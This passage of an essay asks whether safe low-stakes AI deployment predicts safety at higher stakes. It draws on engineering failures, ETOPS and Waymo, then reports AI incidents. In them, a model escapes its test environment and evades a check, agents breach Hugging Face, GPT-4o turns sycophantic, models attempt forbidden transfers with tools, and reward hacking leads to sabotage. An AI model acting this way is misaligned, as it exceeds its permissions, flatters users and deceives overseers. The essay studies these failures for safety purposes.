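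This is good evidence that small tests can help predict rare failures, and it is an advance on counting failures alone. The method's main assumption is that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that attackers adapt to a model and that users may take it into new settings as its abilities become clear. The method also assumes that the ten riskiest test requests are typical of the extremes and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, while popular models handle billions.

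The method therefore helps a company that wants to offer the same chatbot to a thousand times as many people. To turn the chatbot into a payment agent, the company would need a new sample, drawn from payment tasks. It could collect this sample in a simulated bank, where a wrong transfer loses no real money, but the forecast's accuracy would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

### Learning from failures and near misses

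Millions of uneventful uses may teach an organization less than their number suggests. The best-known evidence is *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of orbital rocket launches, an industry in which failures are hard to hide. Organizations learned more effectively from failed launches than from successful ones, and knowledge from failures lasted longer. The size of a failure also affected how much an organization learned from it.

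Desai used two space shuttle flights to illustrate how organizations respond differently to success and failure, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). On an Atlantis flight, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged one of the booster rockets. NASA treated the mission as a success, and there was little follow-up. On the Columbia flight that began in January 2003, another piece broke off, and the shuttle was lost with its crew of seven. The investigation produced 29 recommendations. Desai concluded that organizations should analyze small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a major failure.

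The statistics behind such findings are less reliable than they look. Many studies estimate how an organization's chance of failure depends on its total numbers of past successes and past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method regularly produces strong evidence of learning from failure even when applied to random numbers, where no learning can exist.

Every complete stretch between failures in a record is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes when the count of successes in that stretch is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The count of failures then goes up by one and a new run of successes begins, so the failure seems to have led to learning. Both patterns appear even if each result is as random as a roll of dice.

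The paper also examines about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. The usual method suggested that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day of surgery, but it suggested twice as much learning when random numbers replaced the real deaths. A better method, which looks only at recent operations, found that a patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher when the previous patient had done so, on a base of roughly 1 percent. This is no sign of learning, but it doesn't rule out slower learning. A hospital that takes six months to investigate a death and change its procedures would show no benefit in the next ten operations.

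Madsen and Desai's study used the suspect method, and Baum and Dahlin's study of railroads and Haunschild and Sullivan's study of airlines used variations of it. These studies' conclusions may still be correct, since the variations could have reduced the problem, but they are weaker evidence than they seemed. Staats and Gino's study of heart surgeons found that individual surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The method's flaw would have pushed the result in the opposite direction, so it can't explain that finding. The transplant paper's findings are consistent with field studies in which hospitals and other organizations rarely learned from everyday errors, often because employees expected blame and did not report them.

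Near misses can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge managers of space missions. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster only by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and higher than one who had made the same decisions but been unlucky. In a later decision about a risky operation, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to go ahead than people who did not, even though both groups had the same estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley think surviving a risk makes it feel smaller.

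How people describe a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but did not relax in the same way when they saw it as one that had almost happened. An AI company can apply this to its incident reports with little effort. If an agent deletes a test database, the company could report that no customer lost any data, or that the agent would have deleted every customer's data if it had held a different password. The second description is more likely to lead someone to change the permissions.

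These experiments used hypothetical decisions, often with students, so the size of the effect in a working company is uncertain. But the results match what NASA did with loose insulation, and they suggest a particular risk of low-stakes deployment. When stakes are low, many failures have no consequences, so employees can easily count them as successes.

### Easy cases and hard ones

Most early uses of AI are easy as well as harmless, and a long run of easy cases may be poor preparation for hard ones. One test of this comes from fertility clinics in Britain. The government publishes their success rates, which gives them a reason to turn away patients who are unlikely to conceive. In *Selection at the Gate*, Mihaela Stan and Freek Vermeulen (2013) found that clinics that accepted more of the difficult patients had lower success rates at first but improved faster with experience. Difficult patients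 forced doctors to experiment and to discuss their work, and what they learned also helped them treat ordinary patients.

Nobody assigned patients to the clinics at random, and the doctors who welcomed difficult patients may already have been more eager to learn. If the finding is right, though, experience carries over better from hard cases to easy ones than the other way round, which is discouraging for a plan that starts AI on easy tasks such as drafting emails.

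But a case can be hard without being dangerous. A developer can ask an agent to run a simulated company for a month, with misleading instructions, broken tools and users who try to trick it, and nobody is harmed if it fails. The developer can also invite outsiders to attack a system that protects nothing of value. A company can therefore start with difficult problems while the stakes are low, and Stan and Vermeulen's results suggest that the difficulty of those problems determines how much it learns.

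Hospitals also provide some of the best evidence that experience carries over between different tasks. David Urbach and Nancy Baxter (2004), in *Does It Matter What a Hospital Is "High Volume" For?*, compared death rates for five major operations in Ontario. For most of these operations, patients were more likely to survive in hospitals that performed the operation often. They were also more likely to survive in hospitals that often performed one of the other operations. For example, pancreatic surgery patients seemed to do better in hospitals that removed many lungs. Sometimes this link was as strong as the link with experience in the same operation.

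Large hospitals may have more money and better staff, so practice need not be the cause. If practice is the cause, the benefit probably comes from what the operations have in common. Skill in lung surgery is of little use in pancreatic surgery, but patients in both need anesthesia, intensive care, and nurses who notice early that something is wrong. An AI company's equivalents are its logs, monitoring, on-call engineers, and ability to shut a system down quickly. A company can practice with these on a chatbot and use them again on a payment agent, even if the two systems fail in completely different ways.

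## Carrying a safety record into new conditions

Equipment and procedures reused from an earlier system can also cause the next one to fail. Engineers show that they work under particular operating conditions, meaning the range of tasks, users, environments and permissions in which a system has a safety record. A change in one of those conditions can make a harmless feature lethal, and people may not look for the danger because the record is good.

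### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4, particularly in its software.

The condition that changed was horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight. The software calculated a number related to that velocity and tried to store it in a format that holds nothing above 32,767. The number was too big, so the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any error. A backup unit running in parallel with the same software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed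 unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The calculation served no purpose after liftoff. Ariane 4 kept it running for about the first 40 seconds of flight to allow a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, a feature launch crews used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature. The Board presumes engineers left the calculation in because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

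The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated signals from the new flight path would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the idea in 1992. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

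The Board also argued that software should be presumed faulty until shown to be correct, and criticized the opposite view. Brundage's disagreement with OpenAI over GPT-2 was also about which of these presumptions to adopt. The Board's most practical suggestion was to supply every critical device with a statement of its limits. An AI company might state, for example, that testers had tried its filter on single requests in English, but not on tasks that run for hours.

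### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Those models could work without the computer, which only added convenience, and their hardware interlocks kept the beam from firing in an unsafe setting. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software.

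AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors that remained after testing. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason for the figure.

A cancer center in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then corrected it so quickly that one part of the program used the new entry while another kept the old one. The radiation machine stopped and displayed an underdose. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient, whose prescribed dose was 180 rads, had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months later. The same fault killed a second patient at Tyler that spring.

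The machine became more dangerous as its operator gained experience, because editing the entries quickly triggered the fault. Leveson and Turner note that the operator's typing had become more efficient with practice. The hospital's physicist also had to practice before he could trigger the fault at will, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist explained that the entries had to be quick. Two years of safe treatments had included too little fast editing to reveal the problem.

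The Therac-20 had the same fault. At a teaching center in Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students started using it, and then not again for months. The students' unusual corrections at the keyboard were triggering the fault, and the protective circuits were blocking the beam. Each blown fuse was a near miss, but nobody understood this until a physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents and investigated. Leveson and Turner write that "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", and the Therac-20's record was good evidence about the whole machine but very poor evidence about its software.

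A person who reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it can catch errors before they cause harm, much as the Therac-20's circuits did. An agent that acts without waiting for review removes that check, and the model's own safeguards may also weaken when it works as an agent. The developer may not know how many errors users had been catching, because a user who spots a wrong account number usually corrects it without reporting it. Counting those corrections while the stakes are low would give some idea of the errors an agent would act on without review.

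### Bridges

Bridge designers change the operating conditions of a proven design when they make it longer or lighter. In 1977 Paul Sibly and his thesis adviser, A. C. Walker, published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes the pattern they found among prominent bridge collapses. A force that was secondary in early bridges of each type came to determine whether larger ones stood, but designers kept using methods that ignored it.

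At the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, that force was the wind. Nineteenth-century engineers had seen wind destroy suspension bridges, so they stiffened the decks with trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that by the 1900s designers hardly considered the danger and gradually left the stiffening out. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 at the George Washington Bridge, and its span was more than twice as long relative to its width. The bridge collapsed in 1940 in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. The investigation found that the design had followed accepted practice. Other suspension bridges had already moved in the wind, some of them alarmingly, and Sibly and Walker thought this could have warned the designer.

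The profession had forgotten why it took a precaution, which differs from the fading of skills that Benkard measured at Lockheed. An AI company could forget in the same way if it dropped a slow approval step because nothing had gone wrong for two years.

A good record was also a direct cause of the Dee Bridge disaster in England. The engineer Henry Petroski, writing in American Scientist (2004), quotes a historian's account of the government inspector who approved the bridge in 1846. The inspector disliked this kind of iron beam but virtually admitted that he approved it because so many apparently successful examples already existed. The Dee Bridge was the longest of them, at nearly 100 feet, and it collapsed the following year.

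Sibly and Walker's pattern fits some cases less well than others. Scotland's Tay Bridge, which fell in 1879, had no spans longer than engineers of the time were used to, and the president of the inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained. Sibly and Walker also noticed that the major collapses came about 30 years apart, though they said this might be coincidence. Petroski used the interval to predict another failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables attached directly to towers. Several such bridges did vibrate, but engineers fitted them with dampers and none collapsed.

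Petroski then counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, that swayed so much that their owners had to close them. They illustrate the mechanism well because the slight sideways push of people walking had never mattered on shorter, stiffer footbridges. But the prediction is hard to prove wrong if swaying footbridges can count in place of a collapse. The Paris bridge also shows the limits of testing, because it swayed on its first day even though 150 people had danced on it beforehand to a beat chosen to reveal such weaknesses.

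### Twin-engine airliners

Airlines have moved far beyond their old operating conditions without a similar disaster. A twin-engine jet can fly on one engine, but on a long ocean crossing the second could also fail before the plane reaches an airport. US rules therefore kept such jets within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed an exception. The exceptions became a program called ETOPS, for extended operations. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the program's steps and their conditions.

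| Year introduced | Maximum minutes from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience required of the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 | none specified | no minimum |
| 1985 | 120 | about 0.05 | 12 months with the same airplane and engine |
| 1988 | 180 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 (North Pacific only) | as for 180 | existing approval for 180 minutes |

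The FAA also wanted each combination of airplane and engine to have about 250,000 engine-hours of service, though it could accept fewer. At the strictest limit, that many hours would be expected to include five shutdowns, enough to estimate a rate and study the causes, which the manufacturer then had to correct.

A rough calculation shows why the FAA could rely on this number. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a twin-engine plane has one engine stop about four times in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that the other engine stops within the next three hours is about six in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, a plane that is always three hours from an airport would lose both engines about 2.4 times in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take more than a billion flight hours without a double failure. The FAA could instead infer the rate from single shutdowns,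 which are common enough to count and usually harmless.

For a plane two hours from an airport, the same calculation with the looser limit of 0.05 gives about ten double failures in a billion hours. The move from 120 to 180 minutes let planes fly farther from an airport but lowered the calculated risk, because the FAA also required more reliable engines.

The assumption that engines fail independently is the weak point. Ariane 5's two guidance units stopped together because they shared a fault, and a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could stop both. ETOPS therefore includes special procedures for maintenance that affects both engines. The FAA also considered other dangers that grow with distance, such as a cargo fire that outlasts the extinguishing system. For polar routes, it added plans in case fuel began to freeze or passengers were stranded in extreme cold.

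After approving a type of airplane and engine at one level, the FAA continues to monitor engine shutdowns across the world fleet. If the rate for that type rises above its target, the FAA asks the manufacturers for a remedy. It can also order repairs or withdraw the approval.

In 2007 the FAA extended many of these rules to passenger jets with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. The jets' operators objected that 35 years of safe flying proved the rules unnecessary. The FAA replied that conditions had changed. More flights were crossing remote regions with extreme weather, and the US military had abandoned airfields in the Pacific and the Aleutian Islands where a plane in trouble might once have landed. Most of the old record came from routes that stayed reasonably close to an airport.

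By 2004, airlines were making more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985, and the rate of engine shutdowns had fallen by more than half since the 1980s. Much of that fall was presumably due to better engine technology rather than the ETOPS rules. According to a Boeing executive quoted in AINonline's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011), the company's twin-engine jets had made more than seven million ETOPS flights since 1985. By 2011, the FAA had approved the Boeing 777 for routes up to five and a half hours from an airport.

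### How the 777 replaced experience with testing

Boeing wanted airlines to fly the 777 on 180-minute routes from its first day in service, before it had any service record. The FAA agreed to consider this if Boeing met the requirements in the agency's *Special Conditions* (1994). Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, whereas earlier rules had required only that a plane be able to survive one. It had to show that it had removed the causes of past shutdowns and diversions on other airplanes. It also had to run an engine through 3,000 cycles, each representing a flight, and a complete airplane through 1,000. The number and kind of failures during testing had to be no worse than expected for jets already approved for 180-minute routes, and Boeing had to fix every problem that could affect safety on long routes.

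The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99 percent of the problems that had shut down engines on earlier ETOPS airplanes had appeared within that many cycles. Most were basic design or manufacturing faults that thorough testing could find, and few were random.

One critic wanted Boeing to start at 120 minutes and move to 180 only after 20,000 engine-hours in service, or 50,000 for an engine with new technology. Another pointed out that no test program could measure such low failure rates with confidence. The FAA conceded this and set no numerical shutdown rate for the tests. In a test of 10,000 engine-hours, for example, an engine with five times the shutdown rate allowed for 180 minutes would have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing without a shutdown.

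The argument therefore depended on whether engineers understood the causes of failure well enough to do without the count. The FAA cited the Airbus A320, whose shutdown rate was seven times the limit four months after it entered service but below the limit by 16 months. The A320 had only two shutdowns in two years, so the early rate was high because it had flown so few hours. This is a fair reading, but two shutdowns can't show much about reliability either way.

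The FAA also agreed with a critic that past experience may be irrelevant once a new design differs enough from the old one, but it did not say how much difference that would take. It relied on new tests to confirm that each lesson from an older airplane worked on the 777.

The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180-minute ETOPS flights on May 30, 1995, about a week before its first commercial flight. FlightGlobal reported at the time that European regulators were set to allow only 120 minutes. The FAA's approval did not cover the 777 with General Electric engines, which needed its own 1,000-cycle test. According to FlightGlobal, that test started too late for this version to meet its planned clearance date of December 1995. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) replaced the fixed number of flights with a demonstration under ETOPS flight conditions, which put more weight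 on whether the test resembled real use.

Engine makers had decades of shutdowns to study. An AI company that wants to replace experience with testing in this way would need its own version of the 99 percent figure. It would have to know how much testing was usually enough to expose the causes of serious failures in earlier systems, and have reason to think that new models fail from similar causes.

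### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has expanded by city and by type of road. It opened fully driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after trials with its own employees. Each new city or type of road shares much with the previous ones, so these expansions are intermediate steps of the kind that help in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model.

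By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. Waymo estimated that their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 91 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. This is strong evidence about serious injuries on city streets, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would have had only one or two over the same distance. The record also provides little evidence about freeways, where a crash at full speed is far more violent.

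Despite their safety record, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally. American drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its lights flashing, because children may cross the road. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars, at least five of them after a software update meant to solve the problem. No child was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars that December.

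None of these violations was a crash, so they didn't affect the crash comparison. They became known because the district's buses carry cameras. A company that counted only collisions would have seen an excellent record until a car hit a child.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Waymo's cars could handle a dark traffic light, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. When lights failed across much of the city, so many cars sent requests at once that replies were slow, and stopped cars blocked streets. The delay had been minor when requests came in one at a time. This fits the pattern Sibly and Walker described, in which a factor of secondary importance becomes the main one as a system grows.

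### What separated the cases

| Case | What changed | Compared with the old conditions? | Dangerous quantity measured? | Could the step be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity | No | Not before the flight | No |
| Therac-25 | Fewer hardware interlocks | Not for software errors | No, the machine displayed an underdose | Yes, but only after harm |
| Tacoma Narrows | A lighter, narrower deck | Not for wind | No | Hardly |
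| ETOPS | Distance from an airport | Yes | Yes, engine shutdowns | Yes |
| Waymo | Cities and road types | Partly | Crashes yes, school buses at first by others | Yes |

Comparing the new conditions with the old is usually the precaution that takes the least effort. Ariane 5's engineers knew the new flight path and had a list of the seven variables at risk, so they could have checked one against the other before launch. The comparison is harder when nobody knows which condition matters. Any reasonable list of differences between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 would have included the missing interlocks but not the Tyler operator's typing speed. Asking what the interlocks had been preventing might have led someone to the blown fuses in Chicago.

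Measuring an event helps most when it happens often, does little harm, and is one of the steps that can lead to disaster. Engine shutdowns meet all three requirements. So do an AI agent's attempts to exceed its permissions, as long as the permission check blocks them.

Being able to reverse a decision helps little unless someone notices the problem and is willing to act. Hospitals could have stopped using the Therac-25 at any time, but AECL had claimed that a modification made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious injury in January 1986, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew of an overdose in Ontario. Both Tyler patients received their overdoses within three months of that reply. The FAA, by contrast, had shutdown figures for the world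 fleet and did not have to rely on a manufacturer's opinion.

However, famous failures are a selected sample. Investigators write reports about rockets that explode, and few people study reused software that works. Sibly and Walker began with accidents, so their study can't show how many designers stretched a proven design just as far and built bridges that are still standing. Investigators also know afterwards which variable to look at, which makes the missing check seem more obvious than it was.

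Disasters alone cannot show whether comparing new conditions with old ones prevents failures. Suppose 1,000 organizations move a proven system into new conditions, and 900 of them skip the comparison. If nine of the 900 have a disaster and the other 100 have none, investigators will find that nobody made the comparison in any of the nine cases. But 99% of the organizations that skipped it had no disaster. At the same failure rate, the other 100 would have had only one on average, so their clean record could easily be luck. The successful examples are selected too, since ETOPS attracts attention partly because it worked. A fair test would follow every such move in an industry, including the uneventful ones, and compare failure rates with and without each precaution. Until then, the case for the precautions rests mainly on how the failures happened and how much work the checks would have taken,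 which for Ariane 5's missing test was only a ground simulation.

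## What AI deployments have taught, and where the lessons stopped

The strongest case for iterative deployment comes from a model that OpenAI used internally in 2026. OpenAI had trained it to work on its own for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. At first, OpenAI allowed only limited, monitored use.

During that period OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. In one case the model was told to share its results only within the company, but it left its closed test environment and posted them on a public website. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and got around a check blocking it. Earlier models had stopped at such barriers and gone back to the user.

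Neither action did much damage. The posted results described a quicker way to train a small language model. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but other people had already built on the method, so the company could not undo the disclosure. If the model had posted a hospital's patient records, withdrawing them just as quickly would have been too late to protect the patients' privacy.

OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the incidents into new evaluations and found that improving on them also made its models behave more safely in real use. The models had been worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained them to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught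 considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This lesson passed through all four necessary steps. People noticed the failures, recorded them as tests, and applied them to the same model in the same use. The company that learned the lesson also controlled access to the model, whereas three organizations had to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse. But the evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the evidence of the problem, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on incidents it had used to design them, and the record covers only several weeks.

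The episode also shows that OpenAI could not rely much on its earlier safeguards. Many of them checked one action at a time, which suited assistants that finished quickly. In a long task, each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. More steps also mean more chances for a single serious unwanted action. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 at each step, it is about 1 in 1,000 over ten steps and about 1 in 10 over 1,000 steps. OpenAI discovered what its safeguards lacked by running long tasks, much as Jovanovic and Nyarko's producer has to use a new technology to remove the last of its uncertainty about it.

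Pausing also depends on staff judgment. OpenAI paused one risky system in 2026 but not another. On June 27 of that year, a security tool alerted the company to agents moving through its network in an unexpected way during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had also reached accounts at other companies.

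### The update that flattered its users

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, meaning too eager to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

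The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

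A larger trial would probably not have helped. People tend to like agreeable answers, so their ratings could rise even as the answers became too agreeable, and more ratings would then only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. It then changed its release process. Problems such as deception and unreliability can now block a release even if the only evidence is testers' judgment. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

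OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it expected this one to be fairly subtle. This is close to Trager's ideal of frequent releases with small changes. Small steps did not prevent the failure, but they made the update easy to reverse, because a better version was ready to replace the faulty one. The reversal could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

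OpenAI also realized that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. Users had moved the product into higher-stakes use without any decision by the company. If a developer judges the stakes only at launch, its judgment can soon be out of date.

### Giving a chatbot tools

Researchers can test how well safe behavior carries over from chatbots to agents by giving a model similar requests with and without tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) did this in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to stay under the limit. Over 1,500 runs in total, two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received five kinds of request under three conditions: without tools, with tools in a bank that blocked forbidden transfers,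 and with tools in a bank that let them through.

The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation. Without tools, a violation means advice that breaks the rules. With tools, it means an attempted or completed forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | none reported | 76 |
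| Requires arithmetic first | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claims special authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Describes an emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Llama never broke the rules in text, but with tools it broke them in more than half of its runs on average. In one example from the study, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 and quoted the limit. With tools, it answered the same request by proposing two transfers of $1,000. Mistral did break the rules in text, although the paper's summary describes both models as perfectly compliant there. Mistral did no worse with tools than without them on plain requests and emergencies.

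These figures come from two older models and one task, and most of the requests were stress tests. A chatbot without tools also loses nothing by refusing a transfer it could not make, so its clean record is weak evidence. This weakens the comparison, and it equally weakens a company's argument that its chatbot's record supports deploying a payment agent.

Yu and colleagues add that guardrails can hide a model's attempts to break the rules. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 percent of runs when the bank blocked them, and completed them in 41 percent when it did not. The second figure comes from runs without a guardrail, so the difference doesn't measure how many attempts a guardrail hides. Blocked attempts are still worth counting, for the same reason the FAA counted engine shutdowns.

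Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on requests for protected data in fields such as finance and law. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules. When the developer's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 79 percent of the cases where its final answer was a refusal, compared with 7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructions to check authorization first reduced the range to between 1 percent for Claude and 31 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

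Part of Claude's lead came from using tools less. In most of the fields, the benchmark counted any use of a tool with sensitive data as forbidden, so a model that did nothing looked safe. Under neutral instructions, Claude used no tools in 74 percent of runs, while DeepSeek used none in 7 percent. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden actions. The software reduced leaks of private data for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those actions.

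*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of transfer. It took the harmful requests that each of five open models had refused in chat and counted how often a matching request with tools led to an unsafe action. The rates were 10, 13, 23, 29 and 52 percent. For four of the five models, at least 70 percent of refusals did not turn into unsafe actions, so much of the training carried over. Some of that success came from models not using their tools. Command R 7B, which had the lowest rate, used a tool on just 11 percent of harmful requests, and every time it did, the action was unsafe.

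Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in chat. When tools were available, this activity was weaker in four of the five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe actions in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 percent of unsafe actions, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The models seem to have learned more about when to hold back than about how to act safely.

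Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, conclude that developers were wrong to apply refusal training to agents. A model can learn to recognize dangerous text because the harm is in the text itself, but whether an action is harmful depends on the deployment. The same payment may be routine if the account's owner approved it and theft if nobody did. They want software outside the model to limit each agent to the permissions it needs. Their argument for limiting permissions is sound, but they go too far in claiming that training cannot make a model's actions safe. Anthropic had shown a month earlier that some kinds of training can help a great deal.

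### Reward hacking and the repair that covered only chat

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the automatic tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

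*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repair misbehaving models with ordinary safety training on chat-like requests. Misbehavior fell to zero on chat-like tests, so a company that ran only those tests would have concluded that the problem was solved. But up to 70 percent of the misbehavior remained on some tests that required the models to act as agents.

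Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked much better. The developer tells the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit it, but no longer learns to connect this with bad behavior in general. The method cut the wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic began using it to train its commercial models.

Attempts to reproduce these findings have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models, found that the models readily learned to reward hack but showed the wider misbehavior inconsistently. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both the problem and the benefit of inoculation prompting in Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained in an environment without the scoring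 flaws did not develop the problem, so fixing the flaws is also a remedy when developers can find them.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance. Before teaching it to reward hack, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then described reward hacking favorably and kept to this view when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Interviewing a model before its next round of training could therefore badly mislead a company about what that training will do.

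Dubiński and colleagues suggest why a repair can work in one setting and fail in another. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 9 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip. In another experiment, 10,000 examples of good chat behavior removed the visible effects of earlier training on insecure code, but the effects returned when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code.

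Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because instructions resembling those used in training could bring the bad behavior back. The effect was generally smaller when models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, as Anthropic's did. These were small experiments with deliberately bad data, so the percentages don't indicate how commercial models behave. But the experiments do show that a model can behave well on standard questions and still behave badly in settings that resemble the training that caused the problem.

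### Training that did carry over

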